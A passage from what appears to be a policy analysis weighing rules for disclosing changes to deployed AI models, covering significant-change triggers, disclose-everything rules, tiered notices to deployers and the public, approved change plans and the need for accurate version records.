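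| New model behind an old name | Probably a full report | Public notice | New application, unless the plan covers it | Probably a full evaluation | Record, advance notice to deployers, and public notice of any listed effects |

The bare "significant change" rule is the simplest to write and the easiest to evade, because the developer can decide that a change was not significant. It works best when the developer replaces the whole model, which is also when outsiders are most likely to notice without being told.

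A rule to disclose every change removes that discretion, and outside monitors could help check whether a company was following it. But it would require the same notice for a new model as for a corrected typo, so people would soon stop reading the notices. It would also need to define a change. If a company tests ten versions of a prompt on small groups of users in one afternoon and keeps one, it might have to publish ten notices, including nine for versions it no longer uses.

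The poison filter is the best argument for giving different audiences different notices, since the hospital needs details that the developer has good reason not to publish. Deployers should also have duties of their own, and the bank's fine-tuning best illustrates why. The bank can test the answers its customers receive, while the original developer may not know what the transcripts contain or what the helpline is supposed to do.

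The designs can also work together. An approved plan makes most sense for a system with a narrow purpose and serious consequences, such as one that monitors patients. Capability and drift triggers suit large general-purpose models, whose developers can afford repeated tests. Both approaches depend on an accurate version record, because a regulator can't tell whether an update stayed within a plan or passed a threshold unless it knows which version the update replaced.
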